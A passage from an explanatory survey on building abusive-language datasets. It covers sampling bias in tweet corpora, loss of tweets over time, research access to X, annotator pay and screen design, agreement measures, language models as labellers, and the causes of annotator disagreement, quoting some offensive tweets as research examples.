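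To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [*P*(word and abuse) ÷ (*P*(word) × *P*(abuse))]

The value is positive when a word occurs in abusive tweets more often than it would by chance. In Founta and colleagues' data, the ten highest-ranked words were all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets were complaints about women commentating on football.

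Wiegand and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. Even if it caught every abusive tweet, at most one in fourteen of its flags was correct. Such a classifier might well flag the previous section's invented tweet about women commentators, but it would probably also flag many match reports.

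In another experiment, Wiegand and colleagues deleted words from the dataset, then trained and tested the classifier again. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 when they removed 25 topic words that had no real connection with abuse, and to 76.3 when they instead removed the 17 search terms. The search terms had therefore helped the classifier predict the label. For example, "WomenAgainstFeminism" tended to appear in abusive tweets and "gamergate" in harmless ones. These drops probably understate the problem, since they looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

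They also trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 for three of the six datasets. The Wikipedia dataset consists of editors' comments, supplemented with comments from users blocked for personal attacks.

| Training data | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Founta and colleagues | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
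| Founta and colleagues | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Classifiers trained on one boosted dataset performed almost as well on the other, even though one came from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter. Between the two Twitter datasets, F1 fell by about 20 points. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the fall to biased sampling, and the football test supports them. But part of it must come from the two datasets' different definitions of abuse, which remain after the labels are merged. The good results between the boosted datasets are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier that relied on swear words could do well on both.

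Having many tweets from a few authors can raise scores in a similar way. A classifier that recognises the main anti-Muslim account's style or favourite subjects can find almost all the racist tweets without learning anything about racism in general. Wiegand and colleagues note that two research teams had added author information to their detectors and tested them only on this dataset, where such information was bound to look useful. Putting all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set removes this advantage.

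Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared sampling methods across different sources of text. They compared boosted random sampling with topic sampling within the same source, first using the Wikipedia comments and then using comments from news sites. F1 on the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling in the Wikipedia data, and 33.7 and 28.9 in the news comments. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both sources, as Wiegand and colleagues had found, but the choice of source made a bigger difference than the choice of method. This is a good reason not to attribute every difference between datasets to sampling, but it does not account for the result of the football test, which involved only Twitter data.

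Wiegand and colleagues' remedies take fairly little work. A researcher can rank the words in a new dataset by PMI, look for any that should not predict abuse, and add random tweets containing them, most of which will be harmless. Limiting the number of tweets per author reduces author bias. But adding football tweets would not fully repair Waseem and Hovy's data, because many other words are biased too.

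### How tweet datasets decay

Researchers often publish only the IDs and labels of their tweets because of privacy concerns and the platform's terms. Anyone who wants the text has to request each tweet from the platform again, which researchers call rehydration. This fails if the author has deleted the tweet or made the account private, or if the platform has suspended the account. According to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), 6.1% of tweets became unavailable within 24 hours and about 10.8% within ten days.

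In August and September 2019, Menini and colleagues tried to recover the roughly 100,000 tweets in an expanded version of Founta and colleagues' data, and the conversations around them. They retrieved 38% of the abusive tweets and 55% of the others. The real gap may be wider, because their original count of non-abusive tweets seems to include spam, which they say they removed. Only 8,018 of the recovered tweets had an earlier tweet in the conversation. Bourgeade, Li and colleagues later tried to retrieve those 8,018 tweets again for *Humans Need Context, What About Machines?* (2024) and obtained 4,949. The abusive share had fallen from 10% to 8.45%, so about 52% of the abusive tweets had survived, compared with 63% of the rest. Bourgeade and colleagues concluded that the loss made proper comparison with other researchers' results impossible.

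Selective loss of tweets can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of abusive tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On the full expanded dataset, where 32% of tweets were abusive, its F1 on abuse would be 0.84. On the tweets that Menini and colleagues retrieved, where 25% were abusive, it would be 0.82. The surviving abuse may also be less blatant, since blatant tweets are presumably more likely to be reported and removed. That could make a replication harder than the original test, but nobody can measure the difference without the missing tweets. Klubička and Fernández scored 0.71 when they tried to reproduce Waseem and Hovy's result of 0.74. They had lost only 4.35% of the tweets but also had to guess several details of the method, so the missing tweets may explain little of the drop.

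Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets are the most extreme case. Klubička and Fernández could still retrieve almost all of them in May 2017. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) later found only 12 of the 1,970 still available, and 1,920 of the missing tweets came from suspended users. One user had written nearly that many, so a single suspension probably removed almost all of them. Evans and colleagues dropped the racist tweets and used the dataset only for sexism.

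Hateful tweets may disappear only slightly faster than others. Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets in their representative sample were gone after five months, at most about 3 percentage points more than comparable harmless tweets. Datasets that researchers build by searching for blatant abuse, or that depend on a few prolific accounts, may lose more of their tweets. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) re-collected 30 datasets and found that the surviving text was still largely representative of the original. But a small category can vanish without changing a dataset's overall text much.

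Rehydration can also reveal duplicates. Evans and colleagues retrieved 2,411 tweets from a dataset of "benevolent" sexism (condescension that looks like praise), but only 631 were distinct. The rest were retweets with their own IDs. If copies of a tweet are in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by memorizing them.

Founta and colleagues avoided losing the text by publishing it in one file and the IDs in another. The files don't include the conversations around the tweets, so researchers still have to download those from X. Tonneau and colleagues, citing the platform's terms, published only IDs and labels for their 540,000 tweets, so their dataset will also lose text as tweets become unavailable.

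### Research access to X

Twitter used to give academics free access to its data through an API, an interface that lets a program request tweets. X replaced this with paid access in 2023. A team that wants to retrieve a dataset's tweets from their IDs or download whole conversations therefore has to budget for data access as well as annotators, and should check X's current prices and terms before choosing a sample size.

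Researchers can also request data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to give them access. They can ask for public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists illegal content and harm to fundamental rights among these risks, so a study of abuse on X could qualify, but a general-purpose collection of American tweets might not.

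X has made this route hard to use. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the Act for the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, its opaque advertising repository, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer access the data independently, and X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles. The fine did not concern how X handles hate speech, and the Commission is separately investigating illegal content on the platform.

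In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which includes wider access to public data for researchers, and gave X six months to carry it out, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027. The fine is still in dispute, and the United States has announced it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Better access would help with new samples but would not bring back deleted tweets, so a team that plans to label tweets in context should download the conversations as soon as it draws its sample.

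## Collecting labels and measuring agreement

Founta and colleagues collected five labels for each of 80,000 tweets from workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. Workers on such sites are strangers to the researchers and often spend only seconds on each tweet. Their labels depend on the tweet, but also on who took the job, how much it paid, how the instructions were worded and how the screen was laid out.

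### Recruiting, paying and checking annotators

Founta and colleagues' annotators came from 114 countries, with 48% from Venezuela, 9.8% from the United States, 6.3% from Egypt and 4% from India. About 58% reported an income below €10,000. They labelled English tweets, but the published profile covers only their gender, age, income, education and nationality, so readers can't tell how well they knew English or how many would have caught an American in-joke or a coded insult. Someone reading a second language may well find a swear word easier to recognise than sarcasm. If that was true of many annotators, detectors trained on their labels would have learned to look for swear words.

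Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the 135 datasets in their survey gave no demographic information about their annotators. When Menini and colleagues relabelled some of Founta and colleagues' tweets on another site, Amazon Mechanical Turk, they accepted only native English speakers as annotators.

Paying annotators by the tweet rewards speed, and the quickest way to judge a tweet is to look for a bad word. Founta and colleagues started by paying 5 cents for a batch of 10 tweets, a rate they planned to adjust after trial rounds. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) paid £9 (about $12) an hour to people who labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. A worker would have had to label 2,400 tweets an hour, or one every 1.5 seconds, to earn that much at Founta and colleagues' starting rate. Hakimi and colleagues' budget allowed nearly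 ten seconds per comment in the main round.

Researchers use hidden tests to catch annotators who are not reading. In Menini and colleagues' annotation task, one tweet in five had a known answer. Hakimi and colleagues inserted items that told annotators which answers to select, and dropped one of their eight recruits for failing one of the three. They dropped another who passed these checks but disagreed with the rest about which comments were hostile, with an average kappa of 0.13. Removing dissenters will usually raise agreement even if they were right, so a team that does this should report agreement before and after. But Wang and colleagues found no clear account of quality control for 69 of the datasets they surveyed.

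Annotators also have to read abuse for hours. Only nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. The measures mentioned in those papers included briefings, regular check-ins, mental health support and freedom to leave at any time. Hakimi and colleagues warned people about the content in advance and let them pause or withdraw without penalty. This freedom is less useful to annotators who are paid per item, because they lose income if they stop after a distressing tweet.

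Collecting more judgements per tweet reduces the effect of careless mistakes, with diminishing returns. Suppose each annotator independently gives the right label 80% of the time. The majority of three is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, and the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But this only works if the mistakes are independent. If all five annotators see "I'm fucking hanging up now" without its parent tweet, they will probably all make the same mistake, and the wrong label will look certain because they all agreed.

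Hakimi and colleagues had three or six people label each of the 1,200 comments reserved for evaluation, but only one person label each of the 3,800 training comments. This seems sensible on a limited budget, because a classifier can average out some random errors in its training labels, whereas errors in the test labels distort every score.

### Instructions and screen design

Founta and colleagues required workers to confirm that they had read the definitions before starting, but this did not ensure that they used them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Twitter's rule on hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 of them, while the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. Agreement was very low in both groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar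 to kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Content analysts usually want at least 0.80, or about 0.66 for tentative work.

The definition did make people want to ban more tweets, 32.6% compared with 17.6% in the group that didn't see it. People who saw it also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in all but 3.6% of cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. But they may have just been reporting what the rule required, since the text they saw was a list of things Twitter users may not do. The researchers agreed with each other only somewhat more than the participants did. Their alpha was 0.38 on 541 tweets, although they knew the published definitions and had already discarded replies and tweets that were hard to understand.

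More specific rules can raise agreement a lot, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded political texts for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. On one task, they raised their agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 by adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance on mixed cases. They had written the new rules and already read the texts, so other annotators would probably improve less.

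In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. The researchers then split the question, asking separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays those groups negatively. Alpha was 0.49 in the next pilot and 0.43 in the main round. New annotators who had passed a qualification test did this work, so the higher agreement cannot be credited to the split alone. The split did show that people disagreed mostly over whether the portrayal was negative.

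Examples in the instructions can also lead annotators to react to individual words. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, illustrated offensive language with a tweet about getting an apartment. The tweet attacks nobody, but contains "That's right bitch you guessed it". An annotator who follows this example will mark friendly swearing as offensive, and a detector that responds to the swear word will be counted as correct on that dataset.

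Kern and colleagues mainly set out to test the layout of the annotation screen. They took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and randomly assigned each of 917 annotators in the United States to one of five layouts. All annotators got the same definitions, and three people judged each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
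| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

One layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another for the same tweets. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people ticked only one box when both applied. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, since it needs the fewest clicks.

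The majority labels also differed between layouts, with agreement for hate speech at an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60. Each layout had different annotators, so some of that disagreement must come from the annotators rather than the layouts. Kern and colleagues could have measured how much by running a layout twice with new annotators, but they did not.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate detector on the labels from each layout, using a pretrained neural network called BERT. They tested each detector on labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 0.772 with the single screen to 0.802 with two screens and the offensive question first. For hate speech it ranged only from 0.681 to 0.704. These differences are modest, but the detectors also flagged different tweets. For offensive language, alpha between the single-screen detector and each of the other four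 was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among those four. No layout was clearly the best, so they suggest using several in the same project. A team that does so should record which layout produced each label.

### Kappa

Two annotators who both mark nearly everything as harmless will agree most of the time, even if they never agree about an abusive tweet. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

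Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is estimated. Menini and colleagues report 85.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.713 for tweets that annotators labelled in context. They used free-marginal kappa, which assumes that random labelling would choose each category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.856 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.71.

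Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement from how often annotators used each label. If a share *p* of all labels is "abusive", two random labels match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.10, that is 0.01 + 0.81, or 82%.

| Share of labels that are "abusive" | Chance agreement | Kappa at 85.6% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (implied by free-marginal kappa) | 50% | 0.71 |
| 14% (assumed) | 76% | 0.40 |
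| 10% (assumed) | 82% | 0.20 |

The shares of 10% and 14% are assumptions, because Menini and colleagues report the abusive share of majority labels (10%), not of individual labels. With three labels per tweet, 85.6% agreement between pairs means about 22% of tweets split two to one. The abusive share of individual labels must then lie between about 10.5% and 17%, which puts kappa between roughly 0.23 and 0.49.

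Under the assumed shares, if one annotator called a tweet abusive, a second would have agreed only 28% to 49% of the time. If the first called it harmless, the second would have agreed about 92% of the time. These percentages are easier to interpret than either version of kappa, and they show the low agreement on abusive tweets, which can't be seen from the overall agreement of 85.6%.

This does not make 0.71 a mistake, because kappa based on actual label shares can be low even when coders mostly agree, if one label is rare. In four of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 although the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts. Each task had only 100 texts, so changing one label could change alpha a lot. A paper should therefore name the version of kappa it uses and publish the individual labels, so that readers can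 calculate the other versions.

Founta and colleagues' agreement figures need a similar correction. At least four of five annotators agreed on 55.9% of their 80,000 tweets, which they describe as very strong agreement. But 59% of judgements were "normal" and 22.5% were "spam". If annotators had picked labels at random in the proportions found in the data, at least four of five would still have agreed on about 33% of tweets. The observed agreement is clearly better than chance, but much of it is probably on tweets that nobody would call abusive.

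Waseem and Hovy's kappa of 0.84 cannot be compared with the much lower scores that Ross and colleagues report, because Waseem and Hovy's outside annotator reviewed their existing labels instead of judging the tweets independently. A reviewer may accept a doubtful label that she would not have chosen herself. The kappa measures how rarely she overruled the original labels. Of the changes she made, 98% were to "neither racist nor sexist", so considerably fewer tweets might have been labelled sexist if she had started from scratch.

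### Language models as annotators

Labelling comments with a language model costs far less than paying people to do it. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on human labels for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Three of the four neural networks they tested performed better when trained on nearly all of GPT-5.2's labels than when trained on 3,800 human labels. One of them had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.726 for the human labels. Much of the advantage came from having more labels. When the networks were trained on 3,800 labels from either source, GPT-5.2's labels were clearly better for one network and about equal to the human labels for the other three. Every test compared the classifiers' output with the majority label from human annotators, so the experiment still depended on human judgement.

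Recent models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same instructions as the three human coders for 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the coders. When two of the coders agreed on a text in these tasks, the models matched the third 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did. None of the tasks concerned abuse. The coders also had no joint training, which probably made their agreement easier to match.

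In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment. The median kappa between the models and the human majority was 0.54 for offensive language and hate speech together. For comparison, human majorities from different layouts had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 on hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 on offensive language.

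The models were much more consistent with themselves. When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same task, the median kappa was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when they kept the model and definitions but changed the task's design, for instance by presenting six tweets at once or asking for a confidence score. Across combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. For a sample of 3,000, the usual margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, but including the variation from the choice of model and design raised it to 17.7 points.

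These effects are hard to predict. Presenting tweets in batches raised the hate speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. Asking about both labels together made people mark fewer tweets as offensive but made the models mark more, so a pilot with people will not show how a design affects a model's labels. The models' confidence scores were little help, because they tracked the models' own repeated answers better than human labels. A team that uses a model should therefore label the same tweets with at least two reasonable designs before trusting any estimate of how common abuse is. The problem may be larger than these results show, since Reiter and colleagues did not vary the wording of the prompt.

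Giving a model a persona can change its labels even more. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) prompted four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) to answer as each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. On about 20,600 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, two personas in the same model disagreed 63% of the time, although their types differed by only one letter. The personas also differed from the people they were meant to represent. In a survey of 293 people, "feeling" types tended to call more tweets hate speech, but in the models the "thinking" personas were more confident that a tweet was hateful. Larger models may be more consistent, but a team would need to show that before using personas in place of varied annotators.

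A model's consistency is not evidence that its labels are valid. A script that flags every tweet containing a swear word would have a kappa of 1 with itself, even if many of those tweets were friendly jokes. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes this point about a model that rated submissions to public consultations almost identically in five runs. Agreement between different models is better evidence, but different models can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of maths tutoring, models from three families agreed more with each other than with the human consensus, and they erred in the same direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that on contested questions such as hate speech, models' higher agreement may hide real differences of opinion among people.

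Hakimi and colleagues found signs that their models relied on words that often accompany hostility. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when it answered a single question and 21.8% when it answered two. The researchers think the single question let it treat any negative comment with immigration vocabulary as hostile. But the prompt for the single question also counted opposition to immigration policy as anti-immigrant, so part of the drop reflects a narrower definition. Every version of the models, including those given separate questions, found far more hostility than people did in comments about border control, though this was a small topic.

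An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing anyone else's labels. The expert agreed with the human majority on 88% of them, but with another model, Qwen3.5, on only 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. Some of those comments called for stricter immigration policy without insulting immigrants.

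## Why annotators disagree

When an outside annotator reviewed Waseem and Hovy's labels, 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, and most depended on context missing from the tweet. For example, Waseem and Hovy labelled "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist, but the reviewer did not. The writer may have disliked a dessert on the cooking show, or used "tarts" to insult the women on it. When the context was missing, the reviewer tended to choose "not sexist", while Waseem and Hovy had often chosen "sexist".

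Their dispute over the tweet to Kat was about what counts as sexism. Reading the earlier tweets would probably not settle it, though it might well settle the argument about lemon tarts.

### Four causes of disagreement

Annotators can give a tweet different labels for at least four reasons. One of them may have been careless. The tweet may be ambiguous, so that even careful readers interpret it differently. Annotators may agree on how bad the tweet is but have different thresholds for calling it abuse. Or they may disagree about what is harmful because their knowledge or values differ. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the data.

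| Cause | Pattern across tweets | If the same person labels again | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes on easy tweets as well as hard ones | The label often changes | Attention checks, better pay |
| Ambiguous tweet | Many annotators split on the same tweet | The label may change | The rest of the conversation |
| Different threshold | Annotators rank tweets alike, but some flag more of them | The label is stable, except near the threshold | A precise rule with examples |
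| Different knowledge or values | Annotators rank tweets differently, often on particular topics | The label is stable | Background information, if knowledge is the problem |

Suppose one annotator marks 20 of 100 tweets as hateful and another marks 35. If they differ only in threshold, the 35 should include nearly all of the 20. If they agree on only seven or eight hateful tweets, about what chance would produce, then they have different ideas of what is hateful, or one of them labeled the tweets without reading them. Few datasets allow this comparison because it requires the same people to label the same large set of tweets.

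A single split vote rarely shows why annotators disagreed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example of a post that begins "I hate when guys call their girls bitches and hoes" and goes on to tell men to respect their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it not offensive, two rated it offensive, and none chose the middle option. The two may have skimmed the post and reacted to the insults, or they may have read it fully and decided that those insults are offensive even in a complaint about them. Their labels would be the same in both cases, so a detector trained on them would learn the same thing.

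Zhang and Çöltekin also tested how well a program could predict disagreement from the text alone. On three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual spread of ratings was about 0.3 to 0.45. So some disagreement is predictable from the text, which would not be true if it came only from carelessness that affected all posts equally. The rest of the variation may come from who rated each post, but some of it must be noise, since two of the datasets had only four or five ratings per post. The correlations were highest in the third dataset, which had about eleven ratings per post.

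### The boundary between hateful and offensive

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed about 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they split only between hateful and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators set different thresholds for hatred, and that a majority vote silences the values of those in the minority.

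A minority of the disputes, 42.6%, were only about which kind of abuse a post contained. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one annotator had chosen "normal", so the annotators disagreed about whether the post was abusive at all. The study's main significance test (χ² = 135.2, *p* < 0.0001) compares how often annotators disagreed about posts with each majority label, not these two types of dispute. They disagreed about 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones.

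"Offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", and that alone could make it the most disputed category. An annotator who is a little too strict will call an offensive post hateful, and one who is a little too lenient will call it normal. Hateful and normal posts each have only one neighbouring category.

To see how much this could explain, suppose that every post has a correct label, that all annotators share the same values, and that each annotator slips into any given neighbouring category 15% of the time. Annotators are then right about 85% of hateful and normal posts, but only 70% of offensive ones. Three annotators would disagree about

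- 1 − (0.85³ + 0.15³), or 38%, of hateful and normal posts
- 1 − (0.70³ + 2 × 0.15³), or 65%, of offensive posts.

These figures are close to the real ones for normal and offensive posts but too low for hateful posts. Given the mix of majority labels in the test set, annotators would split only between hateful and offensive on about 42% of the disputed posts, almost exactly the share that Muhumuza and colleagues found. Any assumed error rate up to 20% gives a share between 41% and 46%.

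Annotators with firm but different thresholds would also choose neighbouring categories, so the counts fit both explanations. But they are evidence against pure guessing. If annotators had picked labels at random, in the same proportions as the majority labels, only about 18% of disputes would have been between hateful and offensive.

Muhumuza and colleagues had a better test, because HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. On posts whose labels were split between hateful and offensive, this overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not significant. If one annotator had misread the post, the highlights of pairs who disagreed should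 have overlapped less.

Annotators highlighting the same words is decent evidence against random clicking, but much weaker evidence of different values. Two people who skim a post for a slur will both highlight it, and may then choose between "hateful" and "offensive" more or less arbitrarily. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate different thresholds from noise with only three annotators per post and no information about who they were. However, 106 annotators had each labelled at least 50 posts in the training set, so the researchers could have checked whether some of them regularly chose "hateful" when others chose "offensive" for the same post.

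### Who the annotators are

If values cause disagreement, labels should vary with what annotators know and believe. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compares labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers on a dataset of 6,909 tweets. The crowdworkers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. Perhaps people who know the subject are better at telling a hostile tweet from one that only contains hostile words. The comparison cannot establish this, because activists and crowdworkers also differ in their politics and in their reasons for doing the work.

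Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*, the study of 641 annotators and 15 posts that Röttger and colleagues cited. The annotators, all in the United States, rated how offensive and how racist they personally found each post, then answered questions about their attitudes and identity. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing that attacked nobody, and five were in African American English. The table gives the associations with the racism ratings for the anti-Black posts.

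| Annotator characteristic | Association with higher racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | *r* = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | *r* = 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | *r* = −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | *r* = −0.44 |
| Woman rather than man | *d* = 0.34 |
| Black rather than white | Not significant |

Here *r* is a correlation, and *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that a characteristic accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. That is a very large effect for a questionnaire, and it arises because people are unlikely to call a post racist if they agree with it. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts express the same attitudes. In one, the writer asks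 why there is no white history month.

Conservative annotators found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (*r* = −0.37), but found posts such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" more offensive (*r* = 0.17). A difference in strictness cannot explain this, because a stricter annotator would rate both kinds of post as more offensive. The two groups must differ in what they find offensive. A detector trained mostly on labels from people who object to swearing would learn to classify swearing as abuse, even if every annotator had been careful.

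These correlations use each person's average over five posts, which removes much of the noise in single ratings. Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary annotation, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, six people to a post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but the evidence was weaker, and politics was no longer significantly associated with ratings of those posts. This study measured each attitude with a single question, which probably weakened the associations.

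*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) analysed ratings of 5,188 tweets by 291 annotators. White and non-white annotators differed significantly on tweets that dealt heavily with particular racially charged topics, so a comparison averaged over all tweets could miss much of the difference. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied 109 crowdworkers labelling sexist and misogynistic tweets. Their politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how accurately they labelled the tweets and how readily they called them hate speech.

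### How little a group predicts about a person

Groups of annotators can differ on average even when group membership does little to predict an individual's ratings. In Sap and colleagues' study of 641 people, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5 (*d* = 0.30). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator only about 58% of the time. For posts in African American English, offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly by race.

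*Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024) examined annotator disagreement in three studies, in which 1,211 people rated anti-immigrant tweets. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. The first study recruited 368 people, roughly a third each Black, Latino and white. They rated how racist each tweet was from 1 to 9, three times in separate blocks. Martinez excluded people whose ratings were too inconsistent, which left 306. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people disagreed within each racial group about as much as they did across the whole sample.

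Annotators disagreed partly about which tweets were worse than others. Two people could have the same average rating but rank the tweets differently, which would not happen if they differed only in threshold. Political ideology, support for social hierarchy and beliefs about racial inequality explained some of these differences in ranking.

Annotators did agree that more aggressive tweets were more racist. A classifier most easily learns patterns that are labeled consistently. If annotators agree about aggressive wording but disagree about coded political rhetoric, the classifier will probably learn to detect aggressive wording.

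A team that recruits one Black annotator to represent Black readers mostly gets that person's opinion. Recruiting several people from each group is better, and also lets the team measure how much they disagree. Sap and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. Their results support this, since beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts much better than race or gender did. But a short questionnaire leaves most of the variation unexplained.

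### Error or information

Many researchers have treated disagreement as error. Ross and colleagues argue that a classifier cannot learn hate speech accurately from unreliable labels, and that the reliability of human annotations limits the performance we should expect from it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) places hate speech between questions with one true answer and matters of taste, such as a favourite ice cream flavour, but still holds that training data needs some objectivity to be consistent. A practical argument is that a platform must either remove a tweet or leave it up, however divided its users are.

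The best evidence for this position is Röttger and colleagues' experiment, in which detailed guidelines raised agreement on disputed tweets from 74% to 94%. The guidelines could not have worked so well if annotators' values had kept them from applying a common rule.

The opposing position is that disagreement is information about a contested concept. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, object that agreement scores and tests against a gold standard both assume a single correct label, which hate speech may not have. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) adds that majority votes can hide systematic differences due to annotators' backgrounds and experiences.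 A majority vote would hide, for example, conservatives' opposite reactions to swearing and to anti-Black posts.

Much of this dispute goes away once a project has chosen between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. But many datasets fit neither approach clearly.

Each position still has a weakness. Plank's account depends on annotators usually giving their best judgement, which is doubtful when a job pays half a cent per tweet. Even when disagreement is sincere, a detector should not always learn it. If someone with strongly racist beliefs labels a racist post as fine, the label is informative about that person, but a team building a moderation tool has good reason to give it less weight. The weakness in treating disagreement as error is that annotators can also agree on a bad rule, so the 94% agreement is evidence only that people can follow instructions.

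### Asking the same person twice

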